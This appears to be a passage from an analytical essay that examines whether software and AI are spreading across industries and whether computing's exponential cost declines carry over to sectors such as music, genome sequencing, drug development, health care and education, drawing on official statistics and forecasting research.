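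Andreessen gave a bolder reply in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. The interviewer suggested that Amazon had become a logistics company, protected by warehouses and delivery networks that cost billions to copy. Andreessen answered that carmakers used to tell him the same about their industry, and that Tesla was by then worth more than the rest of the world's car industry combined. He admitted that the other carmakers sold far more cars, but still held that "in the long run, the best software companies win". Tesla's value reflected what investors expected, so it was stronger evidence that many people agreed with him than that he was right.

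Lee may also have checked too early. Sinofsky thinks that almost everyone who forecast a complete upheaval in retail or media was wildly optimistic about the timing, and that the change in retail took a whole career. If so, twelve years is too short a test. This is a fair point about retail, but like Kurzweil's promise of a next paradigm, it gives no date by which the predicted change should happen.

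Lee seems largely right about who owns and runs most industries, and Andreessen seems largely right that these industries now use software in most of their work. Both can be right because they use different tests for whether software has taken over.

### Four meanings of "digital"

People call an industry digital when its firms use software, when software makes up a large share of their investment, when software companies lead the industry, or when its product is data. A hospital chain could meet the first two tests and fail the others. Each test also requires a different kind of evidence.

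American business is already digital if using software is enough. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveys small firms every year. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports that nearly 100% of them now use at least one technology platform and 41% use six or more, almost three times the share in 2022. The first figure can hardly rise further, and under that measure a plumber who sends invoices from an app counts the same as a bank that runs every transaction through software.

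Investment gives a better idea of how much firms depend on software. American businesses were investing in software at an annual rate of $782 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) series *Private fixed investment*. Their total investment was running at $4,364 billion, according to BEA's *Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment*, so software made up about 18% of it. This share measures what firms spend, not how much of the work the software does. A free program that a firm downloads adds nothing to it, however useful the program is. A national total also doesn't show how much of the spending came from each industry, such as banking or farming.

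Official statistics reveal little about whether software companies lead an industry, because statisticians group businesses by what they sell. An online shop counts as retail whether software engineers or shopkeepers run it. People who argue about the question therefore use market values, as Andreessen did with Tesla, or lists of companies, as Lee did.

The closest official measure of products that are themselves data is the digital economy account from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). BEA's *How Big Is the Digital Economy?* (2023) puts the digital economy at $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10.0% of US gross domestic product (GDP). This is the latest official figure, since BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists no account for a later year.

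The measure is too broad in one way, because it covers hardware, online trade and paid digital services as well as software. BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) attributes 16% of the total to online trade between businesses, where the product might be steel pipe ordered on a website. Software alone accounts for 24% of the total, or about 2.4% of GDP.

In another way, the account is too narrow. It misses most of the value of free services and doesn't count the work that software does inside a hospital or on a farm. About 96% of the jobs it counts are in five sectors: information, professional and business services, wholesale trade, manufacturing and retail. Health care and education hardly appear because of how the account is defined, so their small share doesn't show that they lack computers.

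By this measure the digital economy has grown faster than the rest of the economy, but not explosively. In 2022 it grew by 6.3% after inflation, against 1.9% for the economy as a whole. *Digital Economy Accounted for 9.6 Percent of GDP in 2019* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, used an earlier version of BEA's data and reported that the digital economy's share of GDP rose from 7.8% in 2005 to 9.6% in 2019. At that rate the share would take about 47 years to double. Falling prices complicate this, because the share does not change if people get twice as much computing for the same money.

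A broader definition, which also counts advertising and content creation, gives a much higher figure. ITIF's *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026) cites a study for the IAB, the trade association of online advertisers, that values the American digital economy at $4.9 trillion. US GDP was a little over $29 trillion in 2024, so the share was probably nearer 17% than 18%, still far above BEA's figure for 2022. Most of the gap must come from the difference in definitions, because the digital economy's share took fourteen years to rise by two points and is unlikely to have risen by seven in the next two years.

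### How many firms use AI

AI is the newest kind of software to spread, and the statistics on it are much more recent. Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share has risen since, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026 and 25.0% four weeks later.

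Changes of wording make these figures harder to compare with others. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for marketing or accounts. The programmer Simon Willison traced the effect in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In September 2025, about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question. By February 2026, after the question was widened to any business function, about 30% said yes, and most of that rise probably came from the new wording. By October the share was about 41%.

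In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and explained the old name in brackets. The next reading for all firms was 24.2%, slightly below the last one under the old name, so the change does not seem to have confused many people.

Firms have predicted their own AI use accurately. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the Census figure for June was between 20.6% and 21.7%.

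Other surveys give much higher rates, mostly because they cover different people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, counts all firms equally, then weights them by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

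| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms that used AI in some business function | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | People in the US who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| The Tribune | US small businesses in Goldman Sachs's programme | 86% |

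The Census figures are the best guide to how widely AI has spread across firms, because the sample represents all American employers. But in the unweighted figure, a café with three staff counts as much as Walmart. Weighting by employment corrects this but overstates use, because most employees of a firm that uses AI may never use it. The Goldman Sachs figure covers owners who chose to take a business course, so it is probably a poor guide to small firms in general.

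AI use varies a lot between industries. In the Census results for early May 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance used AI, against about 14% in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on national Census data, puts farming, transport and construction near the bottom. This fits Lee's expectation that AI would mostly affect industries that deal in information.

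Education and health care, the two industries that disappointed Andreessen, are taking up new software at least as readily as the average industry, but they still rely on schools and hospitals. Education is among the leading users of AI. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses used AI at the start of October 2026, three percentage points above the national rate. An industry can therefore use more digital technology without changing in the ways Andreessen predicted.

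Much of this use is also shallow. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but they averaged only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, where 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

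### Does AI replace software companies?

In early 2026 many investors came to think that AI would destroy the software business. If a language model can write a program on request, or do the task directly, a customer has less reason to pay a software company a monthly fee for each employee. Sinofsky called the idea nonsense. He argued that most processes at work and at home still have no good software, so cheaper programming will lead to far more software. His main precedent was the personal computer. People expected it to make data centres obsolete, but as the number of PCs grew from under 100 million to nearly a billion, data centres grew too.

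Sinofsky is probably right about the amount of software, but this doesn't guarantee the income of the companies that sell it. If the price of programs falls by 90% and customers buy three times as many, they spend 70% less. Media, another of his precedents, shows that an industry can grow while its firms fail. There is vastly more media than 25 years ago, but many of the old media companies shrank or closed. Sinofsky works with an investment firm that has long backed software companies, so he has a stake in the answer.

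Official data so far show no fall in demand for software. Software investment, adjusted for price changes, was about 14% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to BEA's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*. BEA reported a further rise in the second quarter, mainly in ready-made software, but based that early estimate largely on a judgement about the trend.

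These data cannot show who will earn the money, because BEA also counts software that a firm writes for itself as investment. A bank that cancelled its subscriptions and built its own tools with AI could leave the total unchanged. Software would do more work whether firms bought it or built it. If the pessimists are right, software companies will lead fewer industries while those industries use more software.

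### Spread and speed

Nearly every industry now uses software in its work, and in that sense Step 1 is true. If Step 1 means that software companies have taken over industries, it is only partly true, because this happened in music, video and photography but not in hospitals, schools or hotels.

Even the stronger version would not imply any acceleration, because the share of firms that use a technology cannot exceed 100%, so adoption has to follow an S-curve. Suppose switching from paper to software saves a clinic 10% of its staff time, and 5% of clinics switch each year. The average saving then rises by half a percentage point a year for twenty years and levels off at 10%. For it to rise further, the software would have to keep getting better at the tasks that take up the staff's day.

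Firms can hand more tasks to software after they first adopt it, and counts of users don't measure this. But the executives in the four-country survey, most of whose firms already use AI, expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. The number of firms that use software also doesn't measure how fast the software, or the work done with it, is improving.

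## Do information technologies improve exponentially, and do other technologies?

Step 2 of the argument is that information technologies improve exponentially. For computing, a widely used long-run price series comes from Nordhaus, whose 20% threshold marks an economic singularity. Nordhaus (2015) wrote in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012.

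### What 53% a year means

The figure of a 53% annual fall in price is too large if taken literally. Over 72 years, the price would drop by a factor of more than 10^23, but the cost axis on Nordhaus's own chart covers only 16 powers of ten. The figure makes sense if it describes 53% annual growth in the number of computations a dollar buys. That growth compounds to a factor of about 10^13 over 72 years and is equivalent to a fall in cost of about 35% a year (1/1.53 is 0.65). Computing per dollar would then have doubled in just under 20 months, close to the pace in Kurzweil's figures up to 2005, whereas the literal reading implies doubling every 11 months.

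Researchers quote the same trend in different ways, so anyone comparing technologies has to check which measure is being used. If a price halves every year, the cost falls by 50% a year, but performance per dollar grows by 100% a year. Statisticians often prefer the logarithmic rate, which is μ in the formula p = p₀e^(μt) for a price p at time t. In this example, μ is −0.69. These measures differ widely for computing but nearly agree for slowly improving technologies, since a 3% fall in cost is a 3.1% gain in performance per dollar.

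Nordhaus thought that chips might have improved more slowly in the last decade of his series. He wrote that better software and running many processors at once seemed to have made up for any slowdown in many uses. Kurzweil's figures also show no slowdown in computing per dollar since 2005.

According to Nordhaus, the speed of the fastest supercomputers grew by 82% a year from 2007 to 2015. He put the 2015 record at 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second and calculated that supercomputers would reach 10^18 by 2017. The first machine to do so on the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, was Frontier in 2022. Most of the error seems to come from a misplaced power of ten, because the fastest machine of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, ran at about 3.4 × 10^16. From there, growth of 82% a year would have reached 10^18 early in 2021, so Frontier was only about a year late. But a government can also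 get a faster machine by buying a bigger one, so these records are a poor guide to the price of computing.

### One chip, several measures

Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip, not its price or speed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted this number for chips made since 1959 and extended the line from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year. The forecast came true, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

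For decades, chips improved in other ways as their number of components grew. A chip has a huge number of nearly identical parts, and engineers can halve the area of each part by cutting its length and width to 71%. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without producing more heat per unit of area. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so by repeatedly shrinking them engineers could make chips that had more parts, ran faster and needed no extra cooling. Few other products can be improved this way. Nobody knows how to build a car that drives 1,600 miles on a gallon, for example, and shrinking its parts wouldn't help.

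Soon after 2000, the clock speed of personal computers stopped rising along with the number of components on a chip. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, had risen from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling about every 26 months. From 2002 it levelled off at around 3.5 billion, because very small transistors leak current and faster chips would have overheated. The number of components continued to rise, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

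How much a customer gains from more cores depends on the job. Suppose a chip starts with one core, and the number of cores doubles every two years while the clock speed and price stay the same. One customer's program has to do 10% of its work in order, but can divide the other 90% among the cores. By Amdahl's law, it takes 0.1 + 0.9/n of its original time on n cores. A second customer has thousands of small, unrelated jobs and runs a separate one on each core. All figures in the table are relative to year 0.

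| Year | Clock speed | Cores | Speed on the single program | Small jobs finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 12 | 1 | 64 | 8.8 | 64 |
| 16 | 1 | 256 | 9.7 | 256 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 1,024 |

This chip's clock speed has not increased in 20 years. For the customer with many small jobs, the improvement is perfectly exponential, and the chip's cost per finished job falls about a thousandfold. The customer with the single program gets a result less than ten times faster, with almost all of that gain in the first 12 years. Between years 12 and 20, the number of cores rises sixteenfold, but this customer's wait shortens by only about 12%.

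This example understates the benefit of parallel computing, because people often use extra cores to run bigger jobs instead of running the same jobs faster. The part that has to run in order may be a much smaller share of a bigger job, so the amount of work done can keep growing almost as fast as the number of cores. This is the case for a firm that searches ever larger collections of data. The table shows why the price of a calculation can't be used as a measure of the price of a finished task, but it doesn't show that computing stopped improving.

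AI services have a similar problem. Many providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose the price of a token falls by 90%, but a newer model writes ten times as many tokens before answering. The price of an answer stays the same. The newer answer may be better, and a customer who is happy with the old model's answers may be able to get them for a tenth of the price. The price per token, the price per answer and the price of an answer of a given quality are all accurate measures, but only some of them show exponential improvement.

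Energy efficiency matters most for data centres and battery-powered devices. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 19 months between 1946 and 2009, so it kept growing exponentially for several years after clock speeds had stalled.

### Do other technologies improve exponentially?

Some computer scientists think sustained exponential growth may be unique to information technology. Bill Gates similarly called exponential improvement rare and said the example of IT had confused people. If they are right, step 2 describes something special about computing.

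In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) compared computing with energy by extending a method they had first applied to information technology. The method tracks broad functions instead of particular devices, so a data series can continue when one device replaces another.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues disagreed directly with Gates. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including computer hardware, chemicals, energy and products such as beer. They concluded that information technologies improve faster than the others but follow the same kind of curve.

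Farmer, a physicist who works on complex systems, and the economist François Lafond later analysed a similar set of data in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They estimated a logarithmic rate for each of 66 technologies. The table converts ten of their estimates into yearly falls in cost and halving times.

| Technology | Logarithmic rate | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
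|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 39% | 17 months |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | −0.36 | 30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | −0.12 | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | −0.08 | 8% | 9 years |
| Beer (Japan) | −0.03 | 3% | 23 years |
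| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 2% | 35 years |

The top five rows are the five fastest improvers in the set, and polyester fibre comes sixth. Laser diodes, the slowest of the five, improve three times as fast as polyester. In this sample, information technologies therefore form a distinctly faster group, if we count DNA sequencing as one because it turns molecules into data. But the group has only five technologies, and data on more technologies might close the gap.

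Even slow exponential improvement can produce a large change over decades. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013, a fall of about 2,330-fold in 57 years. The cost of transistors would fall by the same factor in only about 16 years. The solar figures cover only the modules. The rest of a solar installation has become cheaper more slowly, so the price of solar electricity has fallen less than the price of modules.

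Some technologies show no clear fall in cost. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 series, including petrol, crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, because their costs did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without a long-term trend, and nuclear power has generally become two or three times more expensive. This is partly because safer nuclear plants cost more, so measuring progress by price per kilowatt-hour makes an improvement in safety look like a decline.

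The remaining 53 series are not a random sample either. Farmer and Lafond used the data that were available, and people are more likely to keep decades of price records for a product that succeeded. Thirty-nine of the 53 series are for chemicals, and their data stop around 1972 because they come from a single book published that year. The evidence supports the claim that exponential improvement is common, but it can't establish what share of all technologies improve that way.

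A slow exponential trend is also hard to distinguish from a straight line. If a cost falls by 2% a year for 20 years, it ends up about a third lower, and a straight line between the same two end points never differs from the exponential by more than about 2%. That is less than the errors in most price data. The cost of a transistor falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 20 years, so its trend can't be mistaken for a straight line. Nagy and his colleagues are probably right that the same formula fits both groups, but the evidence for an exponential over two decades is much stronger for chips than for milk.

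All these estimates also depend on the unit staying the same. Nagy and his colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate transistors that came before it. Television sets improved greatly in quality, but the price per set doesn't reflect this. A unit that accounted for quality would probably show faster progress for many consumer goods.

### An estimate for almost every technology

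In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee tried to avoid hand-picked examples by sorting US patents into 1,757 domains. Each domain is a body of inventions that achieve the same function with the same scientific principles. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the domains cover 97% of the US patent system. Earlier work had measured improvement directly in only 30 domains, which held less than 15% of the patents.

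The researchers used those 30 domains to calibrate a formula that predicts how fast a domain improves, based on how central its patents are, on average, in the citation network. A patent is more central if it has more links to other patents, or more important ones. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor of how fast it improved.

The average predicted rate was about 19% a year. More than 80% of the domains improved by less than 25% a year, and hair removal and wrinkle treatment were slowest, at 2%. The formula gave 36.5% for computer chips, a little below the 41% that a doubling every two years implies. 201 domains were faster than that, and most of them depend on software and algorithms.

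This is the best support for the idea that information technologies as a group improve unusually fast, but the highest rates are hard to believe. The top domain, a type of system for exchanging information and providing support through several channels, has a predicted rate of 216% a year, which would make it about 100,000 times better in a decade. The amount of data such systems can handle may have grown that much, but it is hard to think of anything users would notice that has improved as much.

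Nobody can check this rate against measurements. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in software or clinical medicine. The formula therefore gives its most extreme results in a field with hardly any data to base them on. The team has also founded a company to develop the predictions commercially, which is another reason to test them independently. The ranking of broad fields may well be right even if the rates at the top are far too high.

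### How reliable are the trends?

To find out how well such trends predict later costs, Farmer and Lafond went back to past dates in their data, extended the trend of the preceding five years and compared the result with what happened next. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts, for periods of up to 20 years. Their model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock. In this model, a bad year leaves the cost permanently higher than it would have been, so errors accumulate.

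In the simplest version, the expected squared error after τ years is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimate of the trend, μ, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond added a correction for these runs, the model matched the errors well.

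Their corrected formula gives a central forecast that the cost of transistors will fall about 150-fold in ten years, with roughly a two-in-three chance of a fall between 47-fold and 470-fold. For solar modules, the central forecast is a 2.7-fold fall, with a corresponding range of 1.3-fold to 5.6-fold. The range for transistors is wider because, as Farmer and Lafond found across their sample, technologies that improve faster also tend to have more erratic costs. Even so, transistors would become far cheaper at the bottom of their range, while the cost of solar modules would fall by only about 23% at the bottom of theirs.

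The forecasts also give some evidence about whether technological progress is accelerating. If it generally were, costs would fall faster than an extended trend predicts, but at long horizons they fell slightly more slowly. For forecasts of up to 11 years, the difference could be chance. For longer forecasts that seems less likely, although fewer technologies have enough data.

Computing may be an exception over longer periods. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over many decades, so they suggest that a fixed rate may describe Moore's law well only for 50 years or less. This agrees with the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart of twentieth-century machines.

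### Time or production?

Extending a trend also treats progress as a function of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, based on the cost of building aeroplanes. Wright's law makes cost depend on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Each doubling of that total reduces the cost by the same percentage, perhaps because people learn by making things. The formula is y = Bx^(−w), where y is the cost, x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants.

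Nagy and colleagues used the same method of forecasting from past dates to compare Wright's law with a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and with four other rules. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. A later test of the two leading rules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly better. It also found that the two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

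The two rules perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially. Suppose the cost is y = Ce^(−at) and cumulative production is x = Ae^(gt), where a is the rate at which cost falls, g is the rate at which production grows, and C and A are starting values. Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into the first gives y = C(x/A)^(−a/g), which is Wright's law with w = a/g. As long as production grows exponentially, past prices can't show whether time or production is responsible for the fall in cost.

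The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law matters a lot if production stops growing exponentially. If cumulative production of chips has doubled every two years and their cost has halved just as often, both laws fit perfectly. If annual production then levels off, the cumulative total rises in a straight line, and the next three doublings take about three, six and twelve years. After 20 years of level production, Wright's law predicts that the cost will have fallen about 8-fold, while Moore's law predicts about 1,000-fold.

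Under Wright's rule, computing can keep improving exponentially only if its market keeps growing exponentially. This looks like a problem for step 2, although the evidence doesn't settle it. Cheaper chips sell better, so falling prices may have caused much of the growth in production, rather than the reverse. Nagy and his colleagues also found that annual production alone predicted costs fairly well, which suggests that large factories matter as well as experience. Annual production rarely fell in their data, so they had little evidence of what happens when it does.

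### What it takes to keep the trend going

Chipmakers have paid more and more for each improvement in chips. By a rule of thumb known as Rock's law, the cost of a factory for new chips doubles about every four years. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, then over 20 years a chip gets about 1,000 times as many transistors and the factory becomes 32 times as expensive. If the factory makes the same number of chips, its cost per transistor falls to about 1/32 of what it was, so transistors could become cheaper even as factories became more expensive. But sales have to grow to pay for the factory. If the rule held for another 40 years, a factory that costs $20 billion today would have a successor that costs about $20 trillion.

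Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared the growth in transistor density with the number of researchers that chip companies' research spending could employ at skilled workers' wages. They found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The estimate is rough, because companies also spend research money on goals other than density, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor to erase the trend.

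The number of researchers grew by almost 7% a year, while transistor density grew steadily at about 35%. These figures imply a φ of about 0.8 in the feedback equation dX/dt = gX^φ from the first section, where X is transistor density and the number of researchers is fixed. Density would then keep rising, but its percentage growth rate would fall to about a quarter of its initial value by the time density had increased a thousandfold.

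## Does an industry improve at the pace of computing once it is digital?

Fast improvement in chips supports the economic route only if it carries over to other industries when they become digital, as step 3 claims it does. How much can carry over to an industry depends on how much of its cost is computing.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If computing makes up a share s of a product's cost and other costs stay the same, then free computing would reduce the total only to 1 − s of its original level.

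If copying, storing and delivering songs accounts for 90% of the cost of recorded music, and paying musicians for the other 10%, then s = 0.9 and the total cost can fall to 10% of what it was, a tenfold gain. If software handles the records, billing and scheduling for a hospital stay, and these account for 10% of the cost, then s = 0.1 and even free computing leaves 90% of the cost. Both shares are assumed for illustration and have not been measured.

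If the computing part gets 35% cheaper every year, about the pace in Nordhaus's series, total cost after t years is

C(t) = s × 0.65^t + (1 − s)

Every year, the total cost falls by 35% times computing's current share of it. That share shrinks as computing gets cheaper, so the total falls by a smaller percentage each time.

| Year | Music: cost | Music: fall over the next year | Hospital: cost | Hospital: fall over the next year |
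|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 31.5% | 100 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 20.4 | 17.9% | 91.2 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 11.2 | 3.8% | 90.1 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.06% | 90.0 | less than 0.001% |

For the first few years, music improves almost as fast as computers do. Someone who measured only those years would conclude that the industry improves at the pace of Moore's law. If the non-computing part also gets cheaper, say by 2% a year, both products eventually improve at about 2% a year.

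The calculation holds s and the quality of the product fixed, but both can change. Firms may find ways to turn more of the work into computing, which raises s. They may also use cheaper computing to make a better product instead of a cheaper one.

### Products that became data

Photography comes closest to s = 1. If a roll of film with 24 exposures cost $12 to buy and develop, each picture cost 50 cents. On a phone, one more picture costs almost nothing. But a wedding photographer still spends a day at the wedding, however cheap camera chips become.

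The price of music streaming has fallen much more slowly than the price of computing. In the United States, Spotify charged $9.99 a month in 2011 and $11.99 in 2024, a fall of about 14% after inflation, while computing became many times cheaper. Roughly two thirds of Spotify's revenue goes to the owners of music rights, and faster chips do not reduce that payment. Listeners did gain enormously from the switch to digital, since a month's subscription costs less than many single albums used to and covers tens of millions of songs, but most of that gain came only once, when music became data.

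### Sequencing and drugs

Genome sequencing is the best evidence for step 3 outside computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. According to its figures, as given in DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, sequencing a human genome cost over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. The cost fell about 180,000-fold, whereas halving every two years would have reduced it about 1,400-fold.

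Sequencing gained most of its lead over Moore's law after January 2008, when the centres replaced the older Sanger method with a new generation of sequencing machines. It sped up because researchers had invented a different way to read DNA, not simply because chips had improved. Researchers did also need cheap computing to piece together the short fragments that the new machines produced.

NHGRI's series includes labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing, but it leaves out later analysis, such as finding a person's genetic variants and interpreting them. If the interpretation a doctor needs costs a fixed $500 per patient, cutting the cost of sequencing from $525 to nothing roughly halves the total.

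The official data in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* end in 2022. The only later prices come from companies that sell the machines. According to Front Line Genomics, a trade publication, the market leader Illumina claimed as of 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200. Ultima Genomics' *Redefining high-throughput sequencing* (2026) advertises going "beyond the $80 genome". A fall from $525 to $80 in four years would mean the price halved about every 18 months, but advertised prices often cover only the chemicals, so they may not be comparable with the institute's figures, which include more of the costs.

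While sequencing got cheaper, drug development got more expensive. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. The drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his co-authors named the trend "Eroom's law" in 2012, spelling Moore backwards. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that during those decades sequencing, automated screening and computational chemistry became cheaper by orders of magnitude or came into wide use.

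Computing's small share of drug development can't by itself explain why the cost of a drug rose a hundredfold. It would have left the cost roughly level, so some other part of the process must have become much less productive.

Scannell blames the industry's successes for much of the decline. When patents expire, good drugs become cheap generics, which now make up over 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A new drug for the same illness has to beat a good medicine that often costs a tenth as much as the branded version did. Companies therefore turn to illnesses that have resisted treatment for decades, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease. Researchers lack laboratory tests that predict well which drugs will work in people with these illnesses.

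A poor laboratory test wastes much of the benefit of cheap drug screening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one candidate drug in 1,000 works, and that the test passes 80% of the working candidates and 10% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 101 pass, of which 0.8 on average work, so a company needs about 126 human trials for each good drug. Screening ten times as many candidates gives ten times as many good drugs, but also requires ten times as many trials. If the test passed only 1% of the useless candidates, the company would need between 13 and 14 trials per good drug. Because human trials are expensive, a more accurate test is worth far more than a faster one.

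The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell describes the recovery since then as modest, with approvals roughly doubling from between 20 and 30 a year. The US regulator, the FDA, approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half of them for rare diseases. Cheap sequencing probably contributed to the recovery, because it helps researchers identify patients whose illness has a simple genetic cause and build better tests for these illnesses. It has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less. Each of the newer drugs also has fewer eligible patients.

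The financial data give less reason for optimism. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, although inflation may account for some of the rise. Companies' return on research was 7.0% in 2025, but 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity.

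Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drug candidates in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. It then fell to 22,940 by early 2026, partly because the firm that counts the candidates changed its methods. The number of candidates roughly quadrupled while approvals about doubled, as one would expect if candidates had become easier to find but no easier to prove effective.

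Scannell expected AI to help drug discovery only modestly in the near term, because it was making most progress in steps that rarely hold the industry back. Clinical trials have since begun to test drugs that researchers found with AI:

- Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers reported a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients.
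- Takeda announced in late 2025 that zasocitinib had succeeded in large final-stage trials against psoriasis. Chemists had designed the pill with physics simulations and machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.
- Recursion dropped REC-994, which its software had picked out as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, in 2025. Longer follow-up had not confirmed the early signs of benefit.

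These results suggest that AI can help find molecules that work, but they don't yet show that a larger share of candidates succeeds or that trials take less time. Insilico reports going from target to candidate molecule in about 18 months, but the drug was still in mid-stage testing more than three years after its first human trials.

### Health care and education

Hospitals and schools offer a larger test, because both adopted computers quickly. According to federal surveys, the share of American hospitals with at least a basic electronic record system rose from about 9% in 2008 to about 84% in 2015. Health care spending rose from about 16% of US GDP in 2008 to about 18% in 2024. Life expectancy rose by only about a year over the same period, although it depends on much besides hospitals, including drug overdoses and the pandemic.

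In American public schools, the share of classrooms with internet access rose from 3% in 1994 to 94% in 2005. Spending per pupil grew by about a quarter after inflation between 1994 and 2012. On the long-running national reading test, 17-year-olds scored an average of 288 in 1994 and 287 in 2012. Younger children improved more. We can't tell from these figures what would have happened without computers, but reading scores did not improve at anything near the rate at which chip prices fell.

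Labour probably explains much of this. A nurse's time at the bedside and a teacher's time in class are a large part of what patients and parents pay for, and a hospital that halves its nurses' time at the bedside has usually changed the service. Some steps, such as a bone healing or a child practising reading, also take a fixed time whatever the technology.

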